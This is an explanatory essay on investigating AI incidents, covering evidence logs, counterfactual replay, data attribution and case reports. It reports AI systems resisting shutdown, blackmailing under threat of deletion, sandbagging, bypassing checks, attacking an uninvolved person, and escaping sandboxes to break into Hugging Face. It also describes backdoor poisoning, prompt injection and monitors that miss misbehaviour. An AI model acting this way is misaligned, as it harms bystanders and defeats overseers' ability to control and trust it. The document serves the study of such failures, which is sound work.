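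Recovering the models also made backdoors easier to detect. Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned 24 sign-reading models and tried one black-box and one white-box backdoor detector on each. The black-box detector ran for about two days per model and found none of the backdoors. The white-box detector, run on the recovered copies, took about an hour and a half per model and identified the tampered category every time, though it also flagged an untampered category in four models. Missing the backdoors in nine of the models would do less harm, because their triggers worked less than 13% of the time, but the black-box detector also missed triggers that worked more than 98% of the time. A different pair of detectors might show a smaller gap.

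The largest recovered model had 94.6 million weights, about 1/740 as many as the 70-billion-weight Llama model used in AuditBench. AiP also requires someone to copy the machine's memory while it is running, which hardware memory protection can prevent. A customer who uses a model through an online service cannot copy the memory of the machine running it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) adds that earlier model extraction tools leave out the program code an investigator needs to run and analyse a recovered model.

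Memory may also hold the only record of a conversation. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) studied language models that run on a user's own computer. It used copies of the computer's memory made during live chats, because the software may never write the user's prompts to disk.

### Proving that evidence hasn't changed

After collecting a file, an investigator computes its hash, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Changing one digit in a payment log, for example, produces a different hash. If she gives the hash to someone with no stake in the case, anyone can later check that the log is the one she collected. The hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate when she collected it, since someone could have edited it before then.

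A document store keeps changing, so she has to take a snapshot, a copy of everything in it at one moment. A snapshot taken too late can mislead her. Suppose the plumber's record contained a wrong account number on Tuesday, and a clerk corrected it on Wednesday. A snapshot from Friday would show the right number, and the assistant would appear to have ignored it. So she also needs the store's change history or a backup from Tuesday.

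The chain of custody records who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. An entry might show that a bank engineer exported the log at 9:10 and that the investigator received it at 11:40 with the same hash. If the log then sits on an unlocked laptop for two days and nobody has the earlier hash, the other side in a dispute can argue that somebody altered it. Custody is harder with AI systems because the logs may come from the bank, the weights from its supplier and the network records from a cloud company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found little work on custody across several organisations.

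The model may be the hardest thing to identify. Suppose the bank logs only the product name of the model it rents. The supplier updates the model on Thursday without telling anyone. On Friday the investigator sends it the suspect invoice 300 times without a failure. By the 3/n bound, Friday's model fails on that invoice at most 1% of the time. She has learnt nothing about Tuesday's model, and she may not know that she tested a different one. Unless the supplier kept a copy, nobody can test Tuesday's model again.

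To prevent this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. For example, the supplier could attach a signed receipt to every answer, with hashes of the weights and settings. The investigator would still depend on the supplier to issue truthful receipts, but the supplier couldn't change its account after learning about the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still lacks this capability. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act don't define any such mechanism.

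### What an agent's records should contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that could confirm or rule them out. Causes can lie in how developers built the agent, in its task and surroundings, or in how it handled a particular step. Because many of the records are sensitive, Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

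| Type of record | Put in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The relevant parts of the log, without personal details | Everything that went into and came out of the model and each other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | The exact model and system version, and settings such as how randomly the model picks its words | Training methods and data, test results, and a log of changes for each version |
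| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | Every call and reply, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

Logging each component separately matters because the model may not have received everything the investigator can read. For instance, software between the model and its tools might cut off a long error message, and the agent would carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. An investigator who had only the tool's full output would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the missing part of the message.

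Change logs help because even a developer may struggle to explain its own model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. An outsider with only the final model could hardly have guessed that this combination might be the cause.

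Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer if the agent does risky work such as helping people with financial decisions. Under this recommendation, the bank would keep its assistant's logs for the longer period.

Staeves and colleagues look further than the agent's own records. Their catalogue covers seven stages in a system's life, from planning and data collection to everyday use, and they deliberately put the stages in no order, because evidence about a failure in one may turn up in any other. It includes items that an engineer might overlook:

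- billing records, which may be the only evidence of use if the model is beyond the investigator's reach;
- user reviews, which can show when a system's behaviour changed;
- contracts for rented computers, which identify who else may hold evidence;
- the software as the developer sent it and as the customer received it, since a difference may reveal tampering.

They tested the catalogue on the US investigation of a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Of the 30 AI-related items in the public file, more than two dozen were documents such as company policies, technical descriptions and audits. They recommend starting with these and analysing the model last, because investigators already know how to read documents but have no reliable way to analyse a model. But this was a single case. The car also had a human safety driver, so rules about tiredness and phone use were relevant.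 An investigator of an unsupervised payment agent would probably find fewer useful policies and rely more on its logs.

### What one agent left behind

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines which records the popular agent OpenClaw keeps. OpenClaw is a free assistant that runs on a user's own computer, takes instructions through services such as WhatsApp, and can send emails, control a browser and run commands. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a simulated Linux computer, copied the disk before and after each action, then compared the copies to see which files the action had created, changed or deleted.

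OpenClaw's session transcripts were the richest source. They contained the user's messages, the agent's answers, and each tool call with its result. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript, so an investigator could still read it. Older settings remained in backup files.

However, OpenClaw didn't save the context window. An investigator can partly rebuild it from the agent's notes and the changes the agent made to them, but the transcript doesn't show changes the user made in another program.

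The reasoning in the transcripts was also incomplete. OpenClaw saves only what the model's supplier sends, and some suppliers send a summary instead of the full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but they cite research showing that models often don't mention what influenced their answers. If the recorded reasoning identifies an invoice as the cause, that is a good reason to examine the invoice, but it doesn't prove that the invoice was the cause.

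OpenClaw can start a subagent, a temporary helper for part of a task. The main agent's instructions then appear in the subagent's transcript under the label "user", so an investigator who reads only that transcript might conclude that a human gave the instructions and accuse the wrong person.

The same action didn't always leave the same traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. An investigator who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings, login details and folder layout were consistent from run to run.

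The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and it excluded memory and network traffic. The software was changing quickly, so the exact file locations may soon be out of date.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent may make its decisive mistake long before any harm appears. Suppose the bank divides its assistant into four agents. The first reads the invoice, the second looks up the payee, the third sends the money, and the fourth checks the payment. The third agent sends £480 to the wrong account, but it may have used the account number it received.

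The investigator therefore works backwards from the payment. At each step, she compares what the agent received with what it passed on, looking for the earliest step where the input was right but the output was wrong. If the second agent received the plumber's correct name and returned a stranger's account number, the fault began there. OpenClaw's records suit this method because each tool call shares an identifier with its result, and the session records link a helper to the agent that started it.

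Long runs may be too slow to read in full. If an error stays visible in the system's state once it appears, an investigator can check the state halfway through the run and discard the half that can't contain the start of the error. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the start in a run of 1,000 steps after about ten checks. The state has to include the agents' saved notes. Otherwise, a false note written at step 40 and first used at step 900 would make the error seem to begin at step 900.

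She also has to look for steps that should have happened. If the checking agent never ran, the log has no entry for it, and only the system's design documents would show that an entry is missing. If it ran and approved the payment, it made a separate mistake, which the bank may find easier to fix than the original one.

Ezell and colleagues divide agents' mistakes into four types. In the bank's case, an agent could overlook the account number on the invoice, misunderstand whose number it is, choose to guess when it should ask, or mistype the number in the payment form. They use these types to label observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

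An incident can be hard to classify without internal records. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information about the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot whether the model misidentified the hidden instructions as its user's, or correctly identified them as outside text but followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second.

Even a complete log doesn't establish what caused an incident. Gruber and Hilgert think investigators can often follow the chain from a user's request through the agent's reasoning to its action. Staeves and colleagues consider existing techniques good enough to establish what an agent did, but not to link its actions to a user's input. The two views are compatible if the log is read only as a sequence of events. For example, a log may show that an invoice arrived before an agent made a payment, but to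 find out whether the invoice caused the payment, the investigator has to rerun the step with the invoice changed.

### Missing and altered records

A tool call that appears in OpenClaw's ordinary logs but not in its transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever it starts. An owner who restarts the agent to diagnose a problem may destroy this evidence of tampering, so an investigator should copy the disk before anyone restarts the agent.

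Sometimes nobody made a record. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together. The investigators in that study recovered neither the agents' reasoning nor a structured record of their tool calls. They hadn't looked for reasoning as a category of evidence, and AutoGen's developers had stopped supporting its built-in logging.

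Companies also delete records on schedule or agree not to keep them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A bank customer who notices a wrong payment after six weeks could find that the supplier has already deleted its copy of the records. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest that strict rules about who qualifies for such agreements could at least reduce misuse.

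Staeves and colleagues exclude deliberately destroyed evidence from their model, but they note that a company that tracks users may have shared the same data with others who still hold it. Traces of running programs can also remain in the operating system after someone deletes the agent's files.

A gap in the records may mean that someone is hiding something, or only that the software never made the missing record. To test this, an investigator can install the same version of the software, perform the same actions and compare the disk before and after, as Gruber and Hilgert did. If the record never appears in repeated trials, the software probably doesn't make it. If it appears every time and survives a restart, she has good reason to ask who deleted the original.

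## Testing why a system failed

The bank's log shows that the assistant read an invoice containing hidden text and then sent £480 to a stranger, and that the supplier had updated the model the day before. Either event, or neither, might have caused the wrong payment. The assistant may have handled forty similar invoices correctly, and it sometimes pays the wrong person when it hasn't read an unusual invoice.

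Counting failures across many logs doesn't establish what caused them. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined how attacks reached AI agents in a public set of safety tests. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in a reply from an outside service. That doesn't show that such replies are the most dangerous route, because 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no clear difference between service replies and local files.

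Asking another language model to find the step that went wrong in the log is also unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark of this task.

### Replaying the payment

In a counterfactual replay, the investigator reruns an incident with one element changed and sees whether the failure still occurs. At the bank, she would work like this:

1. She restores everything the assistant had just before it read the invoice, including the model version, the settings, the conversation and the bank's documents.
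2. She swaps the payment tool for a copy that records payments without sending any money.
3. She changes one element and lets the assistant carry on by itself.
4. She repeats this many times and counts the wrong payments.

To test the assistant "without the invoice", she keeps the invoice but replaces only its hidden text with harmless text of the same length. If she deleted the whole invoice, the assistant would have no bill to pay, so the failure would disappear whatever its cause.

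Since she has two suspects, the invoice and the update, she tests all four combinations, with 200 runs each. The results here are invented:

| Model version | With the hidden text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident version | 60 wrong payments (30%) | 4 (2%) |
| Previous version | 5 (2.5%) | 3 (1.5%) |

The hidden text in the invoice raises the failure rate by 28 percentage points on the incident version but by only one point on the previous version, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Without the hidden text, the two versions fail about equally often. The failure therefore requires both the hidden text and the update. An investigator who tested only the incident version would have blamed the invoice alone, and one who always left the hidden text in would have blamed the update alone.

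The bank and its supplier can divide the blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The hidden text adds 1 percentage point if it comes first and 28 if it comes after the update, an average of 14.5. The update adds 0.5 points if it comes first and 27.5 if it comes after the hidden text, an average of 14. The two averages sum to the full rise of 28.5 points, from 1.5% to 30%. But this nearly even split is a convention, and it doesn't show which company should have prevented the failure.

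These rates describe many runs, but the customer wants to know about one payment. On the incident version, 2% of runs fail without the hidden text, so at most about 4 of the 60 failures would have happened anyway. If the replay matches the conditions on the day, the chance that the hidden text was necessary for the £480 payment is at least about 93%, subject to sampling error.

The table also does not show which part of the update mattered. A supplier may change the weights, a filter and the system prompt at once, and the investigator would have to test each separately.

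### Checking the replay itself

All of this assumes that the restored assistant behaves like the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested that assumption on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had identical hashes but did not include the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final scores also matched, so an investigator who checked only the scores, or only compared the copies with one another, would have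 missed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to replay the incident with nothing changed, measure how often the result matches the original, and publish that rate. An exact match may be impossible when the model runs on a supplier's servers, because its answers can vary even with random word selection turned off. The investigator then has to compare failure rates over many runs.

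Unchanged replays also guard against the simpler error of crediting a repair when the agent succeeded only because it had another chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this in a benchmark set in a simulated online shop. A language model reads the record of a failed run and replaces one of the agent's actions, and the agent continues from there five times. As a placebo, the agent also continues five times from its original action. If four runs succeed after the repair and one after the placebo, the repair scores 60 points (80% minus 20%).

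Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis included only failures that recurred in at least 80% of the placebo runs, so a rare failure, such as a payment that goes wrong one time in a thousand, would be much harder to study this way.

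People's reactions are harder to reproduce than software. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's answers in a finished conversation, then replays the messages the user originally sent after it. The user might have replied differently to the new answer. Websites also change, so an agent that repeats a July search in October may find different results.

### Finding the decisive step

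Shah describes a customer service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent has already made the decision before it issues the refund, though that step is an obvious one to suspect.

For each step, Shah's method keeps everything before it as recorded and has the agent choose again from there many times. But choosing again at an early step also means redoing every later step, so even an irrelevant early step will seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment.

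In the four-agent version of the bank's system, restarting from the invoice reader might lead to a wrong payment 30% of the time, restarting from the payee lookup 35% of the time, and restarting from the payment step every time. The payee lookup would then be the point of commitment. The method doesn't cover tools that have real effects, and Shah checked it only on small artificial models with known answers.

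The best place to repair a run may be even later, as with the bank's checking agent. Canale and Soulis credit any repair that works, and state that it need not be made at the earliest cause. A bank can use this standard to stop losing money, but it is unsuitable for determining fault in court.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

If the update made the assistant vulnerable, the supplier will want to know which training examples did it. The direct test is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can do that for each of several million examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

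I(z) = −∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- z is one training example, and θ̂ stands for the weights of the trained model.
- m is whatever the investigator is measuring, such as how likely the model is to choose the wrong account. ∇m(θ̂) lists how m would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and the ᵀ turns that list on its side so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
- L(z, θ̂) is the model's error on the example z, and ∇L(z, θ̂) lists how that error would respond to each weight.
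- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one example into an estimate of how far the weights would move. They move further in directions where the other examples offer less resistance.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights so as to reduce the error.

If I(z) is positive, giving example z more weight in training would increase m. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes m by about −I(z)/n.

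The formula is easy to check on a model that learns a single number. If its training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its error is half the squared distance, it learns the average, 4. For the example 10, ∇L is 4 − 10 = −6. H is 1, and if m is the prediction itself, ∇m is also 1. So I(z) is 6, and removing the 10 should lower the prediction by 6/5, to 2.8. The true average of the other four numbers is 2.5. The estimate is a little off because the formula assumes a small change and the removed example is a fifth of the data.

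For a language model, H would have billions of rows and columns. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), practical methods approximate H, compress the gradients, or follow the model through its training. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers of large models usually stop before that.

Researchers check influence scores by retraining the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the data. For each run, it adds up the influence scores of the remaining examples, then tests whether the totals rank the retrained models correctly. A hundred training runs are practical for GPT-2 but not for a leading model, so there is least evidence for the models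 that investigators are most likely to encounter.

The limited evidence isn't encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers actually removed or reweighted the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may also get a high score because it shares a feature with the failure that merely tends to occur alongside the feature that matters. For example, a search for the source of the bank's wrong payments might return thousands of harmless texts about plumbers.

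An influence score therefore gives a reason to suspect an example, and retraining without that example tests the suspicion. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* applies this test to a fault that nobody planted, in the open model OLMo 2. The model became more likely to answer harmful requests during a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 2's developers had published versions from before and after that stage. Goodfire ranked the training pairs from most to least suspect, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the stage from the same starting point. It then compared how often the resulting models answered harmful prompts with how often a model retrained on the original data did.

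Tracing is easier when an attacker has planted the bad examples, since they tend to change the model in similar ways. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one successful attack. It sorts the training data into groups with similar effects on the weights, makes the model approximately forget one group, and checks whether the attack still works. If it does, the method rules out that group. It repeats this until only the poisoned examples are left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found nearly 97% of the poisoned ones.

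Those classifiers were much smaller than today's language models, and later work has adapted the method to other systems. *UTrace* (2024) covers models that several parties train together while keeping their data private. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gives an automated agent the fine-tuning data and the models from before and after fine-tuning. The agent judges how dangerous the whole job looks, which is a coarser task than identifying the examples to blame. For document stores, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeatedly retrieves documents related to the bad answer and uses a language model to pick out those that could have caused it. These findings are the easiest to confirm, because the investigator can delete a suspect document and ask the question again within seconds, without retraining.

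### Comparing versions and changing features

When the supplier has kept both versions of the model, an investigator can compare them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two methods. With white-box access, she can keep only the strongest single pattern in the difference between the two models' weights, which tends to isolate a behaviour that somebody trained in. With black-box access, she can exaggerate the differences between the words the two models favour until the new behaviour appears in the text.

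Fine-tuning on one narrow subject is especially easy to spot. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training shifts the model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Ordinary updates may leave fainter traces because they mix many subjects.

A newer version of a model may behave better in a test partly because it is more likely to recognise the test. After agents in UK AISI's July tests attacked real targets, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise the exercise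 as a test of their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better aims and how much from recognising the test.

A feature inside a model can also be associated with a failure without causing it. If a feature that seems to represent urgency is active in 80% of the bank's wrong payments and 10% of its correct ones, the bank could use it as an alarm. But the hidden text might activate the feature and divert the payment by separate routes, in which case switching the feature off would not prevent the failure. To test whether the failure depends on the feature, the investigator holds the feature at its normal level while the assistant reads the suspect invoice. If the failure rate drops from 30% to about 2%, the failure depends on the feature. She can also turn the feature up on a clean invoice to see whether payments go wrong. She should also alter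 an unrelated feature by the same amount, in case any disturbance of that size would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect that earlier researchers had found and named emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after such training, and found several features that had become more active, including one they named the "toxic persona". The original model began to give malicious answers when they turned this feature up, and the misaligned models gave fewer when they turned it down.

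Changing the feature affected the answers in both directions, which is much better evidence than a correlation. But the experiment doesn't show that this feature is the only cause of the failure, and turning a feature up by hand can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself. The name "toxic persona" is the researchers' own interpretation of the texts that activate the feature, and the experiment doesn't show that this description is correct.

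### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, uses the term "model forensics" for finding out whether a system's harmful act was a mistake or misalignment. The post calls the act a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. For example, a developer might catch a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that asks a person to approve each deletion will be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter.

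"Knew" is an awkward word to use for a language model. The post avoids this problem by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations, such as these:

- Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. It had taken the material for an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore.
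- Several models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down while they were solving maths problems. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown came first.
- DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test on purpose. It had often read a document about what would happen if it scored too well as an instruction to score lower.
- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test in which it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line telling it to consider what its situation meant for its goals.

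The last explanation is only partly reassuring, because an 18% blackmail rate is still high. The cases were also chosen to make a point, so ten out of ten doesn't mean that alarming behaviour is nearly always innocent. But it does show that the behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is innocent.

*Model Incrimination* proposes a two-step procedure and tries it in six simulated settings. The investigator reads the model's chain of thought for possible explanations of its behaviour, then tests them by changing the prompt or the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for the behaviour, the paper relies on several independent experiments agreeing.

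One of its cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already had many errors, and the new check blocked the save until somebody fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, although its instructions didn't allow this. Its chain of thought included remarks about how much work it would take to fix the errors.

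The cheating fell steadily as the researchers removed errors, as it would if the model was avoiding effort. When asked about the same situation in the third person, the model never said that the errors could stay. It should sometimes have said so if it had misunderstood the task, so the shortcut wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

The researchers tested whether the model knew that its user would object by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would look at. A narrow review would miss the shortcut. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that this could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the test or been confused by the choice. A more basic problem is that the test looks for concealment,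 and a model can knowingly break an instruction without hiding it.

Testing one explanation at a time can also mislead, as it would have with the invoice and the update. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs, and in none when the surveillance was replaced with something mundane. Removing only the ethical material cut the rate to 35%, and also removing several other concerns, such as the legal ones, cut it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the stronger reasons had been removed.

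Mythos 5 attacked the open-source maintainer in UK AISI's test, and its reasoning described him as part of the exercise. To find out whether the model was simply misinformed, Järviniemi and colleagues removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary it had been working from. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model resume its task in a simulation 25 times from each version of the summary, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

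With about four additions, the model's output stated more often than not that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in three runs.

A mistake about the facts can't fully explain the attack, because correcting the facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. It is less clear whether the attack was misalignment in the post's sense. The model gave its answers when asked a question, but it attacked while deep in a long task, when it may never have taken the harm into account. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, but say that their evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained it.

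A model can distort any of these experiments if it recognises that it is being tested. For its case studies, Anthropic chose records in which the model never mentioned being tested, but acknowledges that this is far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of awareness.

Many runs can at least show whether a failure is consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) splits models' errors into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run. If the bank's wrong payments all go to one account, something is directing them there. If they go to many different accounts, the assistant is probably just unreliable. A consistent error still needn't be deliberate, since an assistant might misread the comma in €1,50 every time.

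### The chain of thought as testimony

Nearly all of these investigations began with someone reading the model's reasoning, which is the best source of ideas about what went wrong and sometimes the only one.

But a reason that appears in the text may have had little effect. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for raising the alarm. Removing the ethical ones had the largest effect in Aditya and Gerson's tests, though they weren't the ones the model mentioned most. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail study, which the July post cites, the sentences about self-preservation had almost no influence on whether the model went through with the blackmail.

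Relevant reasoning can also be missing from a run. Among the models that continued the attack in the simulated version of the UK incident, the share of attacking runs that contained any explicit thought about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%. The lack of such a thought in the other runs doesn't show that the models would have called the attack harmless if asked.

Or the reasoning may favour a convenient conclusion. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 such bad arguments from the models they tested, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. Preliminary work found similar arguments in Mythos 5's chain of thought. A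 monitor that relies on the stated reasons may therefore let the action through. Anthropic found that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

A chain of thought may give the wrong reasons for a model's behavior, so an investigator can check each claim in it against other evidence. If the bank's assistant wrote that the plumber had changed banks, she can remove that statement from the invoice and run the assistant another 200 times to see whether its behavior changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses the same check to train models to report more accurately what influenced their answers. It counts a piece of information as an influence only if removing it changes the answer.

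Models' general descriptions of themselves also carry some information. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* reports on versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers made misaligned and then retrained to be aligned. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the harmfulness of their answers, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90 among the measures. The researchers don't know whether the models were examining themselves or had just learned to talk like a villain. Either way, self-ratings are easy to collect and a bad one is a reason to start an investigation, though it can't explain any particular act.

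Future models may reason in ways that people can't read. Some researchers think this would be acceptable as long as a monitor could still correctly answer questions about the model's behaviour. According to the July post, this isn't enough, because an investigator has to know what to ask. Nobody would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken a set of search results for an attack if its reasoning hadn't suggested it.

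## Case reports: investigations of real incidents

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months and published its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue of traces on the investigation's public file.

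### The Tempe crash

The car's logs showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 100 metres away, far enough to stop. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later labelled her as a bicycle. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to expect people to cross away from a marked crossing.

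The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software sometimes treated her as standing still and sometimes as travelling along the next lane. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to stop false alarms from making the car brake hard, and the delay used up most of the remaining time.

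Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. This form of counterfactual replay suggests that Volvo's braking system would probably have saved her.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although people tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that nearly always works. Uber had video of its drivers but rarely reviewed it, and it had no safety plan or safety manager. The NTSB blamed these failings on an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's weak oversight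 of testing.

An investigator with only the car's logs could have found the discarded positions and the one-second delay, but could not have learned that Uber had no safety manager. The NTSB learned about the company from interviews and documents. It can compel people to hand over evidence, and it didn't need Uber's permission to publish.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI investigated a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the tests the update passed.

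The automated tests gave good results, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related behaviour.

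The user trial may even have made the flattery look like an improvement. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a measure of how much they like an answer can rise as the flattery gets worse. One of the changes in the update had the same problem, because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thought this had weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

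OpenAI is a good source on which tests it ran and what they missed. Its suspicion that several changes combined to cause the flattery is less well supported, because it didn't publish an experiment in which it retrained the model without one of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much better documented, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and others used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

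Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed sandbox. But the sandboxes shared a store of software packages, a product called Artifactory, and the agents began leaving messages for one another in it. They also found a way through it to the internet. The main events, in UTC, were:

- **8 July:** Late in the evening, an agent with a task it couldn't solve started what became the main message board.
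- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board.
- **11 July:** Before dawn, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files. By late afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers.
- **12 July:** Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30.
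- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out those that were left.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
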